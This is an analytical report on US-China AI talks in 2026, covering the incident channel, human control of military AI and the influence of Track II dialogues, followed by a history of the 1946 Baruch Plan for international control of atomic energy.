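Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". This was probably at least partly a complaint about American chip controls. Xi also wanted the two countries to continue their AI dialogue, work together to prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control".

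Two days later, China confirmed the incident channel. The American and Chinese texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* prints side by side, match almost word for word. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. They differ mainly in the name of the technology and the timing of the next exchange, which the White House expected "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". Both texts use the word "next", which suggests that the two governments count the New York session as the first exchange.

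Officials had evidently negotiated this wording together, which was an improvement on Geneva, but they had done less work on the substance. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

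The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry did not confirm this, and China kept using "AI" in its own texts. The ministry's spokesperson said China respected the American choice of term and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

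The disagreement over the name could cause practical confusion. The Trump administration would count a serious accident caused by an ordinary AI system as an "SI incident," but researchers who reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people would not.

AI was seventh of the eight outcomes in the official Chinese list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The list is followed by a separate promise from the two militaries to complete a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An AI malfunction that looked like an attack might fall under both the incident channel and the military one, so officials would need to know which to use.

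### Two agendas for November

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations and reported that Chinese negotiators had been short of time in September and left specific questions for November. Its article on Wallstreetcn, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggests three subjects for the next session.

- Grading risks. The two countries would decide what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour by a model amount to a serious loss of control.
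- Reporting incidents. They would agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and on what should happen if a country fails to report one.
- Involving other countries. They would treat AI governance as part of a wider exchange in which more countries have a say.

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also confirmed that they would set up the alert channel.

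These agendas overlap on incidents and, more loosely, on human control. But the Chinese commentary proposes consequences for failing to report incidents, while Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices, which would not be binding. The Americans would be unlikely to accept penalties, given Trump's reluctance to add guardrails. The account's contacts make the commentary a reasonable guide to what Chinese officials wanted, though it is not a formal negotiating position.

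By Hass's standard, the preparations were better than in 2024 but incomplete. The officials had agreed on two names for the meeting, a month and one shared task. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

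### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The official Chinese report, from Xinhua, contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi called on the two countries to guard against its safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report attributes no remarks on AI to Trump. Trump said the two leaders had discussed superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it, without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese report does not mention "minimum guardrails".

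Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne reported. He also described the agreement more narrowly in the same interview, saying at one point that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and at another that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without involving a human.

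These versions would have different effects. A radar-hunting drone, for example, attacks without its crew's approval. It would break a rule that humans must be involved in "any" military decision, because it picks its own target. A rule that covers only the launch of a major operation would allow the drone, because one drone is hardly a major operation and a crew launches it anyway. The broad version would restrict weapons that armies already use, while few commanders would object to the narrow one.

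"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used about nuclear weapons in 2024. An officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds is involved in the attack but may have little control over it. According to Udinmwen, neither government has explained how the new understanding would work.

China does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's statement. Xi's call for human control is compatible with the statement, but he was talking about AI in general and did not mention armed forces. He had also said almost the same thing in Washington in September, when neither government announced a military agreement. His call is therefore poor evidence that he accepted anything new in Shenzhen.

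China's silence does not show that Bessent was wrong, since he announced the incident line on 21 September, five days before China confirmed it. China declined to confirm the White House's claim about the term "super intelligence", but it has a plausible reason to accept some version of the military principle, because it had already called for human control over autonomous weapons in its 2022 paper for the United Nations. The leaders probably discussed the subject, but no public text shows what Xi agreed to.

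It is also uncertain whether the promised November session of the AI dialogue took place. Five days after the summit, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as due that month, so the leaders' meeting had apparently not replaced it. Neither government seems to have announced a session by the end of the month.

### Restrictions and accusations alongside the talks

The two countries kept competing while they talked. American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models and threatened sanctions shortly before the two governments agreed on the incident line. The Chinese list of outcomes from Washington omits both the accusations and the chip controls, which suggests that the leaders set these disputes aside without settling them.

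On 6 November, He, Bessent and Greer spoke by video about carrying out what their leaders had agreed. The Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American economic and trade restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). The published account does not mention AI, although He and Bessent were also in charge of the AI dialogue.

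Ten days later, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. Trump and Xi met as planned three days after that. After the summit, Bessent defended the controls, saying they had curtailed Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips. He also played down reports that he disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about how strict the controls should be. He said competition would not affect the military understanding, because a rule that keeps humans involved has "nothing to do with competition".

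He may be right about the narrow version of that rule, which would require neither side to give up much. A stricter rule might give an advantage to whichever country ignored it, since a weapon that has to wait for a human decision can lose to one that doesn't. The talks survived the new chip controls when neither government had agreed to anything that would slow its own AI industry. It is much less certain how the talks would fare if either government had to give something up.

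### What changed between 2024 and 2026

| | Geneva, 2024 | Talks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **American lead** | National Security Council and State Department | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| **Chinese lead** | Foreign Ministry department for North America and Oceania | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| **Setting** | A separate meeting on AI | Trade consultations and leaders' summits |
| **Preparation** | Six months, but mismatched expectations, according to Hass | Talks in New York four days before the Washington summit |
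| **Main subjects** | Misuse, chip controls and the role of the United Nations | Incidents, non-state actors and human control |
| **Result** | Separate readouts and no joint outcome | Matching announcements of a dialogue and an incident channel |

The Chinese Foreign Ministry seems to have lost its leading role. On 8 October, a journalist asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent" Chinese department.

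The new leads have several advantages. Both are far more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, and both report to leaders who planned to meet four times in 2026. The New York meeting was their teams' eighth round of trade consultations, so they already had a working relationship. The trade talks also give Chinese officials another place to object to American restrictions, which may be why the two sides could leave chip controls out of their discussion of the incident line.

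The arrangement also has weaknesses. If the trade truce collapsed, the AI dialogue could collapse with it, just as direct military talks stopped in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Officials might be tempted to trade a safety measure for a tariff cut. Neither the US Treasury nor China's economic negotiators are experts in testing AI models or controlling weapons, so they will need help from specialists.

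Matching announcements are a low standard of success, and preparation may not fully explain them. The Geneva delegations discussed broad disagreements about how to govern AI, while Bessent and He focused on a modest measure that both leaders could announce a few days later. The American interest in keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals was also an easier starting point than the Chinese government's misuse of AI.

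### The Miami summit

Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami, their fourth meeting that year. By July, American officials saw the summit mainly as a setting for that meeting, according to sources quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026).

Most of the known agenda is about trade. The leaders still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about the truce, which now runs until January, according to BigGo Finance. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

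In Miami, the two governments could clarify what happened in Shenzhen. If they published the same sentence on military AI, as they did on nuclear weapons in 2024, Bessent's account would become a shared commitment. They could also set a new date for the dialogue or name the officials who will answer the incident line.

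## How far unofficial talks have influenced governments

American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI for five years when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits those discussions with laying the "groundwork" for the agreement. The claim is plausible, but the US government had adopted the principle well before Brookings announced that the experts agreed on it.

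### How an idea reaches a government

The transfer of an idea from unofficial talks into policy usually takes several steps.

1. Participants try out an idea that their governments can disown.
2. Participants brief officials. Some briefings are formal, like the Thailand team's meetings at the Pentagon. Others are casual. A member of that team told DefenseScoop that former officials "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues.
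3. Some participants enter government and take the idea with them.
4. Officials decide whether to recommend the idea to a minister or a leader, and the ministry adopts it, changes it or ignores it.

In Washington, the third step depends on elections, because each new president replaces the senior staff. The best-known Americans in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, Colin Kahl, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, all served in government before joining it, so they know whom to call and what an official can use. Their contacts lose much of their value when the other party takes office. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the official AI dialogue, but the team "didn't seem particularly interested", according to a Los Angeles Times story, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

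Chinese institutes are closer to the state and do not have to wait for an election. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who led the Chinese team in the early rounds, had also chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, according to Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. Ideas can reach officials through someone like Fu, and officials can also use the talks to make requests. At a Track II meeting in Singapore in the spring of 2026, a Chinese think tank representative asked Anthropic's staff for access to the company's Mythos model, and Anthropic refused. American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to a New York Times report relayed in Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*.

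People close to the state may still have little influence over it. An author interviewed by The Wire China was struck by how many people in China were talking about AI safety. The author's Chinese translator replied that this was a conversation among elites and that the Communist Party had little desire to do anything except accelerate.

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 were an early test of whether ideas from the unofficial talks had reached the Chinese government. By then the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met nine times. Yet four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Members of the unofficial dialogue may have had little to pass on about loss of control, because they had concentrated on weapons and some of the Chinese members doubted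 that AI would become so powerful. Still, the dialogue had evidently not prepared the Chinese delegation for the conversation the Americans wanted.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The table shows when the idea appeared in the unofficial talks and in government policy. Most of the government dates come from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

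| Date | Unofficial talks | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| **2020** | The leaders of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue publish its first points of agreement, none about nuclear use | American policy already requires the president's explicit authorisation |
| **2021** | | A US commission urges Washington to affirm human control and seek the same from China and Russia |
| **August 2022** | | The United States, Britain and France commit themselves to human control |
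| **By November 2023** | | American and Chinese officials are negotiating a joint statement |
| **April 2024** | Brookings announces that both teams agree on human control of the final decision | |
| **May 2024** | | The State Department publicly asks China and Russia to match the American commitment |
| **November 2024** | | Biden and Xi endorse the principle in Lima |
| **November 2025** | | A Chinese white paper calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
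| **May 2026** | | The Trump administration reaffirms the American commitment |

The experts seem to have agreed on human control of nuclear use fairly late. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) described the first three rounds of talks and was co-written by John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings. Both teams had already affirmed the points about the laws of war and human oversight that Brookings listed again in 2024. Their third point in 2020 was only that the experts should keep talking, and by 2024 human control of nuclear use had replaced it. The teams may have discussed nuclear use privately earlier, for example in their war games.

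The United States did not need the dialogue to think of the idea. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, called it "existing U.S. policy". The commission wanted the government to say so publicly, partly to reduce other countries' fear of a surprise attack launched by a machine. The United States, Britain and France made the commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

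It was harder to persuade anyone else. By November 2023 the State Department had removed the commitment from a declaration on military AI because it might deter other countries from signing, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). In the same article, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said the White House wanted to discuss the subject with China.

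Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Officials must therefore have been working on it by November 2023, at least five months before Brookings announced the experts' agreement. He says the Chinese were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to differ openly from a partner. In May 2024 a State Department official was still publicly asking China and Russia for a matching statement (The Japan Times, 2024), so the Chinese government had not yet declared publicly what the Chinese experts had accepted.

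The dialogue could still have helped the American negotiators judge what China might accept. In 2021 the commission was unsure whether China and Russia shared the American concern. A Chinese team that included retired officers was a reasonable source of information on that question, and its agreement would have given American officials a reason to keep trying. The commission also noted that Chinese experts had been active in several Track II dialogues on military AI, and saw this as a possible sign that China wanted official talks.

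The wording is weak evidence that the dialogue influenced the two governments. The American commitment of 2022 covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, so it applies to software used to inform a president whether missiles are on their way. The Lima statement and the experts' version cover only the decision itself. American officials may have settled for the narrower wording because they had learned from the experts that Beijing could accept it. But Chinese negotiators could just as easily have cut down the American text themselves.

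China also had its own reasons to agree. The statement committed it to little and fitted its 2022 position on autonomous weapons. The Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces and would hardly want software to decide when to fire their most powerful weapons. Joe Wang, a former official at the National Security Council, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to such a rule. The terms were also vague. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found limited clarity about what states meant by "human control" even a year after Lima. The long negotiation suggests that agreement was harder than Wang expected, but it does not show that China agreed because of the experts.

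The dates are strong evidence against Brookings's claim if "groundwork" means the idea itself, but Brookings may be right if it means evidence that China might accept the idea. Kahl made a more careful claim at the Brookings webinar in January 2025, saying that the experts had agreed on the principle and that the two presidents had then endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, told the same audience that the agreement "came from the publication of a common glossary". That is very unlikely, because officials had already been negotiating for at least nine months when the teams published their glossaries in August 2024.

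The dialogue's more original ideas have had less success. In its first year the teams discussed whether to keep AI weapons away from certain targets or regions, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt the data that train each other's systems. The Chinese team proposed sorting weapons into five levels of autonomy. None of these ideas appears in the leaders' announcements. The nuclear principle does, but it was already American policy. Governments may find new ideas harder to accept, but a dialogue with much influence would probably have persuaded them to adopt at least one by now.

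Dated records could settle most of the question. Notes from the dialogue would show when the Chinese team first accepted the nuclear principle, and records of briefings would show whether either government heard about it before the official negotiation began. Successive drafts of the Lima statement would show who narrowed the wording and when. Testimony from the Chinese negotiators would be even more valuable, because they had to be persuaded. Brookings would have a strong case if they said that their own experts had reassured them, and almost none if they had never heard of the experts' agreement. Most of the public testimony so far comes from participants, who naturally hope that their work mattered, and from Americans such as Sullivan, who saw the Chinese decision only from outside.

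### Kissinger's meeting with Xi

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, could take an idea directly to top leaders. Xi received him in Beijing on 20 July 2023. American officials stressed that he was there as a private citizen, according to Newser's *Kissinger gets a warm welcome from Xi Jinping*. But a source told the South China Morning Post that both sides expected him to tell Washington what he had learned of China's thinking.

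Kissinger had been studying AI for several years. In *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life*, Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of international relations, describes a small seminar that he and Kissinger led for two years. The group, which included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, discussed whether anyone could restrain the most catastrophic uses of AI.

How much Kissinger discussed AI with Xi is uncertain. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, count the conversation as Track II diplomacy and write that it stressed the need for high-level cooperation on AI risks. Officials told reporters that AI had come up during the visit, but the Chinese account, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), does not mention the subject.

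Kissinger's proposals that autumn are better documented. On 11 October he told the Chinese scholar Wang Jisi that the two governments and private institutions should hold dialogues on AI, and offered to coordinate the American side of the private ones. Two days later, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) called on Biden and Xi to discuss AI face to face, perhaps around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. They also wanted an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, modelled on Track II talks in other fields. On 15 November Biden and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue. In a tribute republished by Peking University, Wang wrote that Kissinger and Allison should share the credit.

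They may deserve some credit, since few private citizens could raise a subject with Xi in person. Any influence they had more likely came from the July visit than from the article, which appeared only a month before the summit, when officials must already have been preparing the agenda. But a participant in the Thailand series credited Track II dialogues, telling DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the summit's list of results without them, because they made officials comfortable recommending such a complicated subject to their leaders. Biden's simpler explanation was that almost everywhere he went, every major leader wanted to talk about AI. China had also signalled its own interest.

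Influence could also run the other way. The San Juan Daily Star's *Frustrated by Biden, China courts old friends like Kissinger* quotes Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who saw Kissinger's visit as a sign of Beijing's anxiety about how to persuade Americans. On this reading, Xi wanted to use Kissinger's standing in Washington at least as much as Kissinger wanted to use his own in Beijing. Kissinger died two weeks after the San Francisco summit. His channel depended so heavily on his reputation that it could not easily pass to a successor, while the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has continued under several leaders.

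### Cyberattacks and biological weapons in 2026

Two of the topics that experts recommended in 2024 became more prominent in official discussions in 2026. In April 2024 Brookings suggested that the governments discuss AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, and AI that helps people develop dangerous pathogens. The Thailand group was planning to discuss chemical and biological weapons next. Bessent's aim for the 2026 talks, keeping powerful models from non-state actors, overlaps with much of this.

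Mythos explains the timing better than the experts' advice does. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over the model had led to quiet discussions about reviving the AI talks. Anthropic had raised its concerns with the administration directly, and Bessent had met the heads of the largest American banks to discuss the banks' weaknesses. Neither warning required a dialogue with Chinese experts. In May 2026 Sullivan said that the administration had lacked interest, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

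So many people recommended these topics that it is hard to credit any one group. Sullivan had warned in January that terrorists might use AI for cyberattacks and new biological weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, called for official talks because of Mythos. The German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* also named both dangers before the September summit.

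The unofficial talks may have helped by preparing an agenda for officials to use when they suddenly wanted one. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua dismissed a sweeping agreement as unrealistic and recommended "narrow, issue-specific areas", according to Concordia AI. Her examples included exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents. The governments agreed on an incident channel four months later. But American officials had been exploring an emergency channel before the Beijing summit, so Xiao may have been supporting an idea they were already considering.

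Biology may not even be on the official agenda. The September announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* do not mention it. In July, Edelman thought it "a pretty tall order" for Trump and Xi to discuss anything as sensitive as biological terrorism.

### Are the talks only talk?

Sceptics doubt that people without power can do much for governments that distrust each other. Hass said in the Brookings podcast that he had heard such doubts both inside government and since leaving it. Sullivan, who considers Track II talks valuable, insists that they are no substitute for official ones.

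Critics also question who attends. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, found that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military specialists, with few technical experts or people from industry. Such a group may know how to reach a ministry but lack the knowledge to solve a technical problem or the authority to change what a company does. Xu and Sun wanted to include a wider range of participants and believed the talks could still deepen the official dialogue.

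A more damaging objection is that dialogue lets governments appear active. A government can welcome a dialogue as proof of its responsibility and then ignore the results, which do not bind it. Even an idea that leaders endorse may never be implemented. In July 2026, twenty months after Lima, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

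Edelman conceded that a Track II dialogue can never claim more access than an official one and can only hope to contribute better ideas. He compared it to a United Nations group of cybersecurity experts in which he had served, whose conclusions governments could adopt in part or not at all. This is a fair defence of the experts, but it still depends on governments wanting their ideas. The events of 2026 fit Hass's view that progress comes in jumps, but they would also fit a dialogue that had no influence and happened to be running when governments changed their minds.

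Chinese participants defend the talks as preparation. At the 2025 webinar, Xiao said that when governments are not ready to discuss a danger directly, universities and think tanks should "go ahead and get ready for the future". Her colleague Dong Ting said that work on terminology had kept the two sides talking as dialogue on substance became more difficult. Their argument holds even if most unofficial ideas go nowhere, because a small group of experts is inexpensive compared with the harm a single misunderstanding could do. It would be stronger if officials had used the preparation when they had the chance in Geneva.

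Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, gave a more self-interested reason for Americans to talk. She said that dialogue gives them "visibility into where China is going" with AI, and that without dialogue the United States would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was speaking about official talks, but experts who spend years with Chinese counterparts can learn similar things.

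This benefit is intelligence about what a rival can build, which in the assurance game does not show whether the rival would keep an agreement. It may calm an exaggerated fear or show a government where to press its advantage. Chinese participants who suspect that Americans have come to find weaknesses will probably say less. Americans have the same worry about China, as the alarm in the White House over the request for Mythos showed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he would be wary of an official AI channel because it would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Both governments may therefore find the meetings useful without trusting each other more.

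## The Baruch Plan and the attempt to control atomic weapons in 1946

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and three years later it tested its own bomb. The episode interests people who want limits on AI because the only country with a revolutionary weapon seriously considered surrendering it. Scientists had first raised the idea privately, while the weapon was still secret.

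### The scientists' appeals

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British government told him about the Anglo-American bomb project. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. Bohr urged both leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating controls before anyone used a bomb.

*Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), an open letter to the United Nations, quotes Bohr's wartime memoranda. In July 1944 he warned that any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He thought that consulting early about a shared danger would build trust among the wartime allies, which would help them settle other disputes. By 1950, after years of failed negotiations, he had almost reversed this order, writing that agreement on atomic weapons would itself require more trust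 and that one side had to begin by opening up.

Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), they also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Bohr had close friends among Soviet physicists, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. These friendships made him a natural go-between but also a suspect. Soviet intelligence approached him as a possible source in 1945, according to the Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994).

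Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a second appeal on 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first bomb test. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that every great power would dread nuclear war, so "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent a treaty. The scientists feared that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust, because other countries would hardly believe that a government which had secretly built and suddenly used such a weapon now wanted to abolish it. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island instead.

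However, they did not want a treaty to depend on trust alone, and said that no "paper agreement" would be enough. They suggested rationing uranium so tightly that no country could make a bomb, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, countries that trusted each other more could allow unlimited production and account for every pound of uranium. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August without holding a demonstration first.

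### An authority to own the dangerous work

Governments took up international control of atomic weapons soon after the bomb became public. Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it the next month. To prepare an American proposal, the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three business executives, and David Lilienthal, who chaired a public power company.

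*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants first considered having countries promise not to make bombs, with inspectors to check. They unanimously rejected this scheme because much of the work needed for nuclear power is also needed for bombs, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards.

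Atomic Archive's copy of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* includes an estimate that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the engineers they were watching, and keep track of where scientists worked. The report's consultants doubted that talented people would want such a dreary job. They worried even more about suspicion, because inspectors would challenge their hosts' good faith every day, and a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start a secret programme itself.

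The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from countries. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run the safer kinds of reactor under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because a government running a uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever the mine was for.

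The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alert the others, which would have plants of their own to fall back on. In the assurance game, this reduces the harm of being cheated, so a country needs less trust to join.

The plan had two weak points. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in a substance that would make it useless for bombs but not for power stations. They admitted that the method was not foolproof, and it later proved unworkable. They also required the authority to control raw materials first, but left the order of the other steps in the transition to negotiation. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. In the final chapter, which Atomic Archive also reproduces, the consultants reassured Americans that they would be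 in a favourable position if the plan broke down halfway, because the plants would still be on American soil. Soviet officials could read this too, because the State Department published the report.

### Two plans in opposite order

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the new commission, largely because conservatives in Congress accepted him. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written to draw lessons for AI, recounts that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan. He made important changes to the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946.

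Baruch's main change was to add punishment. He wanted penalties that were fixed in advance, and he wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator. The consultants had relied on early warning, which would leave other countries time to act. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, so there would be no time for a long debate.

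Baruch also stated more explicitly that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. "Before a country is ready to relinquish any winning weapons," he said, it needed "more than words to reassure it."

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that began where Baruch's ended.

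| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous work** | An international authority owns all of it, including the mines | The authority owns or manages the most dangerous parts, with more left to private firms | Countries keep it but may not make weapons |
| **American bombs** | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
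| **Violators** | Early warning lets other countries respond | Fixed penalties, with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto remains |

Both men cited distrust in support of their proposals. Baruch said that nobody would trust a mere promise to renounce the bomb. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation to the United Nations, Gromyko argued that distrust would grow if countries kept producing it. Each wanted the other's country to take the first serious risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits, and perhaps its atomic facilities, while the United States still had atomic bombs it could use against them. The United States, under Gromyko's proposal, would destroy its bombs before anyone knew whether a secret Soviet programme could be detected.

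The General Assembly had asked the commission to proceed in stages, each of which would "develop the necessary confidence of the world" for the next. In the assurance game, however, dividing an agreement into smaller steps does not by itself reduce the trust each step requires, because the gains shrink along with the risks. Stages help if a country learns something about its rival from each one. Baruch's early stages would have tested the Soviet Union, but the Americans would have given up little beyond scientific information. The United States could have completed those stages even if it meant to keep its bombs, so the Soviet government would have learned little about American intentions.

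Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made a similar criticism at the time. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. He also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because other countries could respond to a treaty violation as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided.

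The Soviet position softened that autumn, at least in public. The physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow in October that the Soviet side seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. The historian David Holloway describes these events in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

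At the end of December 1946, the commission voted 10 to 0 for a report that included Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Debate continued into 1948, but the plan was dead by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International control*, an official American history.

### Why it failed

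Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. Better relations could have removed some of these causes but not others, so it matters which were strongest.

Stalin's determination to have a bomb is probably the most important reason the plan failed. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This remark can be read in two ways. If Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, he was untrustworthy in the sense of the assurance game, and no reassurance would have stopped him. If he wanted one because he expected the Americans to keep theirs, reassurance might have mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe give reasons to favour the first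 reading. Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's effects or an arms race, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country.

American leaders were also reluctant to give up the bomb. They had sent most of their troops home and relied on it to deter the Soviet army in Europe. Many expected the monopoly to last for years, and overestimating the size and duration of their lead gave them little reason to bargain it away. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and the technical skill to exploit poor ore quickly. Secrecy made such mistakes more likely. In January 1946 American military planners assumed they had 196 bombs, when they had about seven.

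The order of steps gave the Soviet government a good argument against the plan, but a fairer order might not have been enough to secure an agreement. A State Department plan of December 1945 had been more flexible, allowing one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Still, one country had bombs and the other had none, so almost any order would have favoured one of them.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed information to the Soviet Union, which brought a Soviet bomb closer and made a treaty less attractive to Stalin. The discovery of Soviet spying reduced American trust, though historians disagree about how much it affected policy. The American government also helped the Soviet project by publishing a technical account of its own work in August 1945. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

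Distrust made all of this worse, especially as the United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled over Poland, Germany and Iran, but it was probably not the only cause. The Franck Report had assumed that both governments would want an agreement. By the middle of 1946, each was negotiating mainly to have the other blamed for the failure.

### Would earlier trust have helped?

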